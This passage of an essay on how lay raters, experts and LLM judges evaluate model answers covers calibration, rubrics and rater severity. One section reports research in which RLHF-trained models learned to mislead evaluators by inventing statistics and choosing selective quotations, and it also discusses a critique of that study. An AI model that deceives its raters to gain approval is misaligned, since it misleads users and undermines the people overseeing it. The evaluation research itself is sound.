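Raters who can't judge the content of an answer may rely on how it sounds. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to sound authoritative and persuasive in one version and cautious and uncertain in another. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

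| Hidden instruction | Errors marked by crowd workers | Errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. If every error the workers marked was real, they caught roughly 9% of the errors in confident answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. Their judgments were still fairly consistent, with a Gwet's AC1 for factual errors of 0.64 in the first experiment, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good agreement.

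Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers spread over five versions of the instructions, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers or fewer and is uncertain. The 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent 14 and six errors, respectively. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. They rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own ratings, since they are language-technology researchers and not specialists in the topics of the answers. They probably differed from the crowd workers more in care and time than in subject knowledge.

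The method of combining labels may have widened the gap. The researchers took the most common label among four ratings in the first experiment and used a similar setup in the second. If only one of the four workers looked up a claim and found it false, the other three outvoted that worker.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to detect. In the first task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged answers to questions about a long text. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether a program was correct. In each task, the evaluators saw answers from a model before and after RLHF.

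For the reading task, the researchers tried two models to predict human approval, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences. For the programming task, they used a simpler substitute for human approval: whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar judgments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
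| Reading, trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After one version of the training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They could consult the source text and earned a bonus for correct judgments, but had only three minutes. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Many evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and the trained model had become better at inventing statistics and choosing quotations that seemed to support its answer. In the programming task, the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, but the trained model's faulty programs often passed those tests.

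*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, questions how the models learned to mislead. They examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The model that scored the answers was not given the text. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

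In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the text from the scoring model because real supervisors often lack the time to check long sources. They add that training software commonly cuts texts short. The critique is still a serious problem for the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it matters much less for the study's findings about raters. However the answers were produced, people with access to the source text accepted more of the wrong ones when the arguments were more persuasive.

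### When specialists also miss errors

Raters who know the subject can still misjudge a claim. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed six questions in a field where they had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers, most of them genuine sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error.

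The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four out of five of them were false, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored about 80%, if any verdict other than "supported" counted as correct for a false claim. The specialists must have accepted many false claims about their own field. Checking one such claim can take hours, and few people would keep that up for 40 claims per report.

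Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts from increasingly capable AI systems. Whenever a system's verdict differed from the current one, the system had to supply evidence, and the specialist decided which verdict was better supported. This spares the specialist much of the searching and leaves them to weigh the evidence.

It is unclear whether the same method would help engineers judge financial answers. They would no longer have to find the consolidated income statement, but they would still have to understand why it matters. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues also received evidence with each answer, and some of it was invented. Comparing two opposing arguments may protect raters better than reading one, but Huang and colleagues tested this only with specialists.

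### What non-specialists can check

Non-specialists do well when they can see an error without subject knowledge. More than 97% of the time, the crowd workers in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues gave lower ratings to answers meant for a different request. They also agreed closely on whether a model had refused a reasonable request, with an AC1 of 0.94.

Non-specialist raters can check facts that a trustworthy source states plainly in one place. Every model that Spörer tested correctly named Toyota's legal form, which the annual report states clearly. An engineer could confirm the answer as easily as an accountant. The same goes for names, dates, units and quotations, if the rater has the full document and time to open it.

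Technical training may help raters check whether figures fit together. An engineer who knows nothing about business segments can still multiply Halden's supposed revenue of $840 million by its margin of 18% to get an operating profit of about $151 million. If the report's summary page gives $234 million, something is wrong. The engineer may not know that the model used a division's figures, but has good reason to mark the answer as doubtful and pass it to an accountant.

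## Judging relevance and quality without professional standards

Whether an answer is relevant or good depends on what the reader needs, so it is harder to check than a revenue figure, which a rater can look up. Professional training gives people standards for judging relevance and quality. Raters without that training apply other standards, which suit only some purposes.

### What "relevance" means

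Language model researchers usually call an answer relevant if it addresses the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines relevance as the share of a report's paragraphs that directly address the question, so a ten-paragraph report with two off-topic paragraphs scores 0.8. Omissions don't affect this score because the paper measures them separately.

Researchers who study summaries use "relevance" differently. For example, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. In SummEval, a summary is relevant if it selects the article's important content. The rater has to decide what is important, which is fairly easy for a football report and much harder for a bank's accounts.

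The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets accounting standards for American companies. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) defines financial information as relevant if it could make a difference to a user's decision, either by helping the user predict something or by confirming or correcting an earlier view. For example, an investor can use this year's revenue to forecast next year's revenue and to check last year's forecast.

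Materiality applies the same idea to a particular company. FASB considers an omission or misstatement material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. The definition in *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, from the Australian standard-setter AASB, also covers information that a company obscures. The IASB, the international standard-setter, uses the same definition and has proposed a version for management commentary, where managers discuss the business in words. Long model answers can also obscure information, for example by mentioning a crucial fact only after several paragraphs of company history.

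Neither framework sets a numerical threshold for materiality. A small amount can be material because of what it concerns, and FASB holds that only people who understand a company's circumstances can properly judge materiality. The boards wrote these definitions for company reports, but an investor who reads a chatbot's answer instead of the report needs much the same from it.

### An answer that stays on topic

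Suppose an investor asks a model about the financial security of Halden, the invented pump manufacturer. The model answers: "Halden ended 2024 with $310 million in cash. It owes $900 million at an average interest rate of 3.3%. Its operating profit of $234 million is almost eight times its yearly interest bill of $30 million."

Every sentence is true and addresses the question, so the answer gets full marks for relevance in the language-processing sense. It is also clear and concise, but it leaves out that Halden has to repay $700 million of the debt in 2025 and that lenders now charge companies like Halden 8%.

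Halden's cash covers less than half of that repayment. If the company replaces the whole $700 million with new loans at 8%, its yearly interest bill will be

$$200 \times 3.3\% + 700 \times 8\% \approx \$63 \text{ million}.$$

Operating profit would then be less than four times the interest bill. If lenders refused, Halden could run out of money. Many investors would decide differently if they knew this, so the omission is material.

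An analyst would routinely look for the repayment dates. An engineer could easily do the calculation, but would first have to notice that the dates were missing. Adding a separate criterion for completeness doesn't solve this, because the rater still has to know what a complete answer contains.

Non-specialists can also mark relevant information as irrelevant. If another answer mentioned that Halden's auditor had resigned in November, an engineer might treat this as a digression, while an analyst might consider it the most important sentence in the answer, since auditors sometimes resign because they doubt the accounts.

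Hwang and colleagues found that relevance was a poor guide to which reports experts preferred. Experts, nearly all of them in computer science, ranked reports by AI research systems, and an LLM judge scored the same reports for relevance. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.00 when the experts had picked questions close to their field, and −0.02 when they had written the questions themselves. This may be partly because the judge assessed relevance poorly, as its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' own relevance ratings (0.26 and 0.23).

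### Amateur and expert investors

*Beyond Turing Test* (2024) compared how amateur and expert investors scored investment analyses written by GPT-4 on four qualities. The amateurs' averages were 4.44, 4.13, 4.02 and 4.06, while the experts' were 3.65, 2.80, 3.04 and 2.84. The amateurs' averages were higher on all four, by 0.79 to 1.33 points.

The amateurs were also more likely to change their investment decisions after reading GPT-4's analysis, and more experienced investors were less influenced by it. The experts were more likely to change their decisions after reading analysis by professional analysts.

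The researchers conclude that GPT-4's analysis may be good enough for amateurs but is far from professional standards. The claim about amateurs seems too generous. In the same experiments, investors made accurate trading decisions from neutral summaries, and analyses that argued for buying or selling may have made their decisions less accurate. An analysis isn't good enough for amateurs if it leads them to worse decisions, even if they like it.

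The comparison is limited evidence about engineers who rate financial answers. Amateur investors have at least some interest in investing, and many engineers may have none. The experts may also have been harsher in general, though that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it was much wider on some qualities than on others. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and experts might rate newer ones higher.

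### Crowd workers and researchers rating summaries

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems that predate current language models. Five crowd workers and three people with a background in summarization research scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Haldar and colleagues took the median score of each group and calculated ordinal alpha between the two medians. For comparison, they also calculated how well each expert agreed with the median of the other two:

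| Criterion | Crowd and experts | One expert and the other two, average |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 |

The experts agreed only moderately on relevance, so even a good rater would probably not score much above 0.42. The crowd scored 0.06, far below that.

The crowd's alphas could be negative even if it ranked the summaries in the right order, because alpha also falls when the scores themselves differ. For fluency, the experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd spread its scores more evenly. Two LLM judges also had negative alphas with the experts on fluency, although their rank correlations with the experts were positive (0.25 and 0.30). A difference in severity is a less likely explanation for relevance, because the crowd and the experts gave similar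 scores on average.

The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the criteria. Haldar and colleagues treated a group's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters and calculated alpha between them. Alpha averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts across all six pairs of criteria. The crowd's "relevance" score therefore largely reflected a general impression.

Agreement within each group gave no warning of this. The creators of SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round of rating. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they corrected their scores. On the first-round figures alone, the crowd would have looked like the slightly better panel. (These alphas use a different distance between scores, so they are not comparable with the table.)

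The SummEval experts knew about summarization, not the subjects of the articles, so their advantage was probably a better understanding of the criteria. Mohsin's engineers had backgrounds in language processing, so in this respect they resemble the SummEval experts more than the crowd. They also ranked Gemini last for conciseness and first for relevance, so they were not scoring only a general impression. But a rater can understand what "relevance" means and still not notice that Halden's repayment dates are missing.

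### Readers of literary imitations

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the excerpt closer to the imitated author's style and the one that was better written.

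The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first gave the models a prompt with instructions and examples. In a second condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, with values below 1 favoring the human text. For the quality of prompted AI text, the ratio was 0.13 among MFA-trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. The researchers describe the MFA-trained readers' preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, which is easy to misread. Each ratio compares the odds that the AI excerpt wins with the odds that the human excerpt wins. If the AI excerpt wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, then

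$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that these readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for prompted text are recalculated with this formula, which also reproduces the published percentages for fine-tuned text.

| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
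|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The two groups chose different winners for the quality of prompted text. The readers were choosing between two excerpts rather than scoring them, so a difference in severity can't explain this. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that the models already wrote better than trained writers.

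The general readers also agreed much less with one another. For prompted text, their kappa was 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers. The researchers had expected this because general readers' tastes vary. That is a good explanation for the disagreement about quality, but missing knowledge may also contribute to the disagreement about style, since it is hard to judge an imitation of Annie Ernaux without having read her.

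The MFA-trained readers were not neutral judges, however, because they had also written the human excerpts (though none judged their own) and probably share ideas about good prose. They were less likely to choose excerpts that an AI detector rated as more machine-like, a tendency that was much weaker among the general readers. Clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of the effect. Unlike an investor who doesn't know about Halden's repayment, a reader who doesn't mind clichés has different taste rather than a missing fact.

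### Specialists, clients and their criteria

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians chose the better of two model answers to each of 25 nutrition questions, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for 25 mental health questions. Ten lay users in each field and GPT-4, as an LLM judge, then compared the same answers.

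The lay users made the same choice as GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. The researchers do not report how often lay users agreed with specialists. However, all these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers reduced each group's choices to one verdict on each of 25 questions per field. If so, the lay users sided with GPT-4 on 20 of the dietetics questions and the dietitians on 16. Since each question had only two answers to choose from, the two groups would have disagreed on between 4 and 14 questions. In mental health, the range would be 5 to 15.

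The researchers report a highly significant difference between lay users and specialists. But with one verdict per question, the difference is only four or five questions per field, which could be due to chance.

The specialists' reasons are probably more informative than the percentages. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave the user a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms, though a lay user might reasonably find such an answer direct and helpful. Another preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry over too much detail, whereas GPT-4 often treated more detail as greater clarity. Both psychologists were considering what the reader would do with the answer.

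Specialists and lay users also differ when they write the criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three scenarios in their field. Lay users who had previously consulted a dietitian or tutor did the same. Both groups first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and could revise them after seeing three model answers.

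The dietitians often set exact thresholds. For a question about breakfast cereal, one wanted the answer to recommend options with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fiber and protein. A lay user asked for high-fiber foods. For a person with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, the dietitians wanted the answer to advise against high-fiber foods. The lay users asked for foods that would not cause flare-ups. That is the right goal, but a rater can't apply the criterion without knowing which foods those are.

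Some expert criteria concerned information the user had not provided. Three of the five dietitians wanted the model to ask about a user's weight-loss goals before giving advice. In finance, an analyst might want a model to ask when an investor will need the money.

The lay users asked for things that the specialists missed, such as short answers, headings, plain-language summaries and reasons for the advice. In mathematics, they wanted diagrams, which none of the teachers' criteria mentioned. The groups were small, but the difference is plausible because people who have struggled with a subject may know better than a teacher where an explanation becomes hard to follow.

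### Where lay judgment is the right measure

Developers who want to know whether first-time investors understand an answer should ask first-time investors. An analyst can only guess, and may no longer notice which terms are difficult. Similarly, a publisher of popular fiction would probably learn more about a book's likely sales from general readers than from MFA graduates.

Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend deep experts for criteria that require detailed knowledge, and people with somewhat broader expertise for predicting what general users will think. Their evidence on relevance is limited. Experts agreed with the LLM judge in 43% of 60 comparisons on questions near their field and 55% of 75 comparisons on questions they had written. That difference could be due to chance, and the two sets of questions were different.

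Expertise also makes little difference on some tasks. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave broadly similar results. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had 15 people check explanations of how neural networks work, and the results were consistent across levels of expertise. But the scores were above 4 out of 5, which left little room for the groups to differ.

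Lay raters may become less useful as the flaws in model outputs become harder to see. Reiter describes a study in which therapists and lay people judged whether replies to counselling clients were appropriate. The correlation between the two groups' judgments was 0.74 for replies by GPT-2, an early model, and 0.44 for replies by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's replies had subtler problems, or that the fluency of the replies misled the lay people. The correlation may also have fallen because GPT-3's replies varied less in quality.

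Both parts of the study used the same replies from real therapists, but raters scored them lower when they appeared alongside GPT-3's. The drop was considerably larger among lay people. Their scores therefore depended more on which other texts they had seen, which is a problem if different lay panels rate different models.

In the literary study, by contrast, both lay and expert raters judged the AI text to be better after fine-tuning, and their choices became more alike. Lay and expert judgments can probably converge when better models remove the flaws that only experts minded, and diverge when the remaining flaws are of that kind.

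Lay ratings of clarity may favor incomplete financial answers. FASB warns that leaving complex information out of a report could make it easier to understand but also incomplete and potentially misleading. Non-specialists might well find the short answer about Halden clearer than one with a schedule of loan repayments. Developers who write for first-time investors could ask those investors whether an answer is clear, and ask analysts whether it omits anything material. The two scores should stay separate, because in an average, a high score for clarity could offset a low score for omitting a $700 million repayment.

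## What calibration against a rubric changes

Developers who can't have analysts score every answer may try to train other raters to score as an analyst would. Calibration can make these raters more consistent, but its effect on their accuracy depends largely on how much information the rubric gives about the correct answer.

### A calibration round

The researchers first choose trial outputs like those in the main study. These should include borderline cases, since raters usually agree on easy ones without training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that domain experts write the rubric's categories, decision rules and exclusions, and illustrate them with cases that experts initially disagreed on.

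Each rater then scores every trial item alone. In the procedure for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice written by language models, two raters score the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. Afterwards they compare scores, discuss every gap of two points or more, agree on how to read ambiguous wording, and correct any tendency to score too low or too high. With only two raters, however, the comparison shows which one is stricter but not which one is wrong. The procedure doesn't require raters to discuss one-point gaps, although these can matter on a four-point scale.

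After the discussion, the researchers revise the rubric. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests how well models clarify scientific computing tasks with a user. One annotator scored five trial cases, and the researchers compared those scores with ones they had agreed on among themselves. Where the scores differed, they kept their own and reworded the rubric. This works well if the researchers' scores are right, but if the annotator has spotted a mistake in them, later raters who follow the new wording will repeat it.

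The next step is another test, preferably on new outputs, because raters may remember their decisions on the old ones. Using new raters makes the test stricter because they know only the written rubric. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two domain experts rated about 150 sources against two standards they had not helped write. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for the other standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

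Another round of scoring doesn't always fix low agreement. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators practised on a single episode of an AI agent's work and then labelled 120 episodes. On one of three criteria, they agreed on 65% of the episodes in the first round and 74.2% in the second, with a second-round kappa of only 0.306. The researchers then settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting rather than repeating rounds until agreement reached a target. They kept the original labels to preserve a record of how far the two annotators had agreed on their own.

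Raters can also become stricter or more lenient during a long project, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises monitoring for this. Comparing raters with one another won't reveal the drift if they all change together. A better check is to mix some of the trial answers back into the queue every few weeks. If the same answers averaged 3.2 points at the start and 3.6 a month later, the raters have probably become more lenient.

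### What calibration can and cannot align

Calibration mainly affects how raters turn an opinion into a score. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two annotators gave 5 out of 5 to every answer that an LLM judge had scored 4. They evidently read the top of the scale differently from the judge. The annotators' scores matched almost perfectly (weighted kappa 0.979), so they would probably never have asked what separates a 4 from a 5 if they had discussed their scores with each other. Defining the two scores more clearly could settle that question.

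Discussion can also bring a harsh rater closer to the others, or settle whether to accept "$2.6 billion" for $2,583 million. It is less likely to reconcile different professional standards. The psychiatrists, for example, still disagreed after a 90-minute calibration session.

Calibration also can't supply facts that are missing from the rubric and that no one in the calibration session knows. The earlier answer, for example, gave Halden's revenue as $840 million, which is the figure for its Water division alone. Calibrated raters may all agree that an answer with a wrong revenue figure should lose two points, but they will deduct those points only if they notice the error, and the deduction rule doesn't help them notice it.

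Calibration can raise agreement among raters without making them more accurate, so researchers need to compare the raters' scores with an outside standard. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a suitable design. Seven annotators scored a set of model responses, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and scored again. Three experts scored the same material, so the researchers could calculate how much closer each annotator had moved to the experts' scores.

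### How discussion can spread a mistake

Suppose two raters label 100 answers about company reports as accurate or inaccurate. Both label 80 correctly, 60 as accurate and 20 as inaccurate. The other 20 answers present a division's revenue as the whole company's. The first rater marks all 20 as inaccurate, while the second finds each figure in the report and marks the answer as accurate.

During calibration, one of them persuades the other:

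| | Before discussion | First rater persuades the second | Second rater persuades the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, average of both raters | 90% | 100% | 80% |

Kappa rises to 1 in both cases, although in one of them the first rater has given up a correct judgment. This is a realistic risk because the second rater can simply point to the number on page 42, while the first may have only a vague sense that the table covers just part of the business. A rater can also prevail by being more senior or more confident.

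The mistake spreads further if the raters write it into the rubric. A rule such as "count a figure as accurate if it appears in the report" sounds sensible and is easy to apply. Every later rater would then accept the division's figure, even those who would otherwise have questioned it.

It is unclear how often this happens, and discussion can help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people revised their own answers or a peer's. Agreement rose on all three tasks (on one, alpha went from 0.819 to 0.892), and the paper reports that revision also improved the answers. Seeing someone else's reasoning is likely to help most when people can recognize a good argument, which a rater who has never heard of consolidated accounts may not be able to do.

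Researchers can reduce the risk by having raters write down their reasons before they talk, and by asking an accountant about disputed facts instead of letting the group vote. They should also report agreement from before the discussion. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a pre-discussion kappa of 0.68 for two annotators, on the grounds that later figures would reflect the consensus reached in discussion rather than the reliability of the rubric.

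### General and item-specific rubrics

Researchers can use a general scale such as "Rate accuracy from 1 to 5" for any question, and they can improve it by explaining that a 3 means one minor error and a 1 means several serious ones. But the rater still has to find the errors, however detailed the explanations are.

An item-specific rubric is written for one question and lists what a correct answer must contain. For the question "How did Halden's revenue change in 2024?", an accountant might write:

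| The answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives total revenue of about $2.6 billion for 2024 | 2 |
| Gives growth of about 2% | 2 |
| Makes clear that the figures cover the whole company | 1 |
| Presents the Water division's $840 million or 12% growth as the company's | 0 in total |

An engineer can apply this rubric without knowing what a consolidated income statement is, because the rubric supplies the accounting expertise. The accountant reads Halden's report once, and any number of raters can then use the rubric to score any number of models.

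Many rubrics fall between these two types. A line such as "states the company's total revenue" names what to look for but doesn't give the correct figure. An engineer using it would have withheld the point from an answer that left out revenue, but might well have awarded it for $840 million.

Checking only whether a topic is present can make model answers look far better than they are. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on long professional tasks such as summarizing court cases and writing clinical notes. The models produced content for more than 67% of the items that the rubrics required. But when an LLM judge compared that content with reference answers written by people, the best model's F1 score, which combines how much of its content was right with how much of the reference it covered, was only 26.8%. The models are now old, but a rater who checks only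 for topics would still give credit for wrong content.

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. Ruan and colleagues report that experts spent more than ten hours on the rubric for legal case summaries alone. That rubric lists the topics every summary must cover, but someone still had to supply the correct content for each case.

### Evidence from people

The closest test in finance is *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and finance professionals built financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's results or estimate its value. One task was to calculate the returns from buying the games company Electronic Arts largely with borrowed money. A finance professional wrote a rubric of up to 140 scoring criteria for each of the five types of spreadsheet.

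For ten of the 25 tasks, two or three graders scored each AI-built spreadsheet. Their scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's and at 0.986 with one another. These correlations are not enough to conclude that a detailed rubric allows people without much expertise to score like an expert.

However, the graders had degrees in finance and about two to three years of experience with financial data, so they were not laypeople. They had mostly built spreadsheet templates, not complete financial models, so they had less experience than the lead expert, but they knew far more about the subject than an engineer would. A finance analyst also guided them and checked their scorecards afterwards. Krumdick and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.965 comes from scores before or after that check.

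A correlation also ignores differences in severity, so it would be the same if the graders had scored every spreadsheet ten points higher than the expert did. And since no graders worked without the rubric, the study can't show how much the rubric contributed to their agreement.

The remaining disagreements between the graders and the expert were mostly about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether a number was correct. A rubric can probably settle whether a number is correct more easily than it can settle these other questions, even for people with finance degrees.

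*RubricBench* provides evidence from two raters without a comparable link to finance. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-written ones. In one example that helps explain the difference, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gives credit for asking for the missing rate. The model-written one gives credit for a correct calculation, so a rater who follows it carefully will choose the worse answer, which simply assumes 3%.

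The poor rubrics may have misled the raters or just failed to help them. The benchmark's pairs were deliberately chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. No group rated the pairs without a rubric, so there is no way to tell whether people would have done better than 61% using their own judgment.

Neither study had engineers score financial answers both with and without seeing an expert's answer. The expert's answer seems very likely to help them with figures such as Halden's revenue, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

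### Evidence from LLM judges

Experiments on LLM judges have varied the rubric much more systematically than studies of human raters have. They can suggest which parts of a rubric matter, but the size of the effects may be different for people. A person may skim a long rubric, and an engineer may not know accounting terms that a language model does.

Krumdick and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the spreadsheets. Its scores correlated with the human grades at 0.204 when it used only a general scale from 0 to 100, and at 0.627 when it used the expert rubric. Both figures are imprecise because people graded at most 30 spreadsheets. If each spreadsheet counts as one observation, a 95% interval around 0.627 runs from about 0.34 to 0.81.

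Some of the improvement may come from a more thorough procedure rather than from expertise. With the general scale, the judge gave one overall score, whereas with the rubric it worked through the spreadsheet category by category. Even with the rubric, the judge's scores were too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while the graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded.

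Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the official answer from the rest of the rubric. Six low-cost judges, two models at three levels of reasoning effort, scored answers to Taiwanese exam questions. For 12 questions, Lin removed first the scoring criteria and then the official answer as well:

| What the judges received | ICC(2,1) among the judges |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
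| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell the models' answers apart on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between the scores they gave shrank to about a third. Engineers might show a similar pattern, since they can check a growth rate but can't work out from first principles which figure a company reports as total revenue.

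Lin's conclusion that grading needs hardly any intelligence once the judge has the rubric is a bit strong. The cheapest judges were still capable 2026 models, no person marked the answers, and an ICC measures agreement between judges, not their accuracy. Lin did check that the judges gave almost full marks to the official answers and no marks to blank ones, but those are the easiest cases.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found a similar result for long research reports. Five LLM judges scored 45 reports, which domain experts had also scored. The researchers gave the judges more help in stages:

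| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Alpha among the judges |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgment | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Added: broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Added: 101 detailed rubric items, the same for every report | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Added: an expert's guidance for the particular task | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The 101 general items made almost no difference. The judges agreed more with the experts and with one another only when they also received a list of what a good report on that subject should contain. For comparison, two experts' scores for the same report had a correlation of 0.81.

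Stating the expected figures seems especially important in finance. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FINAUTORUBRIC*, compared automatically written rubrics with expert ones on three finance benchmarks. Rubrics from five existing methods covered between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria when they only had to name the same requirement, but between 13% and 46% when the expected value also had to match. One method, Qworld, named more of the experts' requirements than Lee and colleagues' own system, but its rankings of model answers agreed less with the expert rubrics' rankings than those of any other method tested.

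LLM judges also benefited from human-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. Seven models picked the better answer 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47% to 60% with a rubric they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with one written by people. Six models gained only about 2 to 7 percentage points from their own rubric, while DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19. Even a mediocre rubric was therefore better than none for models, but it remains open whether the same is true of people.

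### Estimating severity with the Rasch model

Training is not the only way to deal with differences in severity. Researchers can also estimate how strict each rater is and adjust the scores. A common method is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre described in 1989:

$$\log \frac{P_{ijck}}{P_{ijc(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

$P_{ijck}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives output $i$ a score of $k$ on criterion $c$. The model compares it with the probability of the next lower score. $\theta_i$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_c$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\lambda_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from a score of $k-1$ to $k$.

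Suppose an answer's quality exceeds the combined difficulty of the criterion and the step from 3 to 4 by 0.5. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If these two raters scored different models, plain averages would favor the model scored by the lenient rater. The Rasch model can correct for this if the two raters scored some of the same outputs, or if other raters' overlapping scores link them.

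The correction is limited because the probabilities in the formula depend only on the difference between quality and severity. If every rater's severity and every output's quality increase by 0.8, the predicted chance of every score stays the same, so the data can't show which set of values is correct. Researchers therefore need an extra rule, usually that the raters' severities sum to zero.

Take three engineers who are all more lenient than an analyst would be:

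| | Severity relative to an analyst | Severity estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Second engineer | −0.8 | 0 |
| Third engineer | −0.4 | 0.4 |

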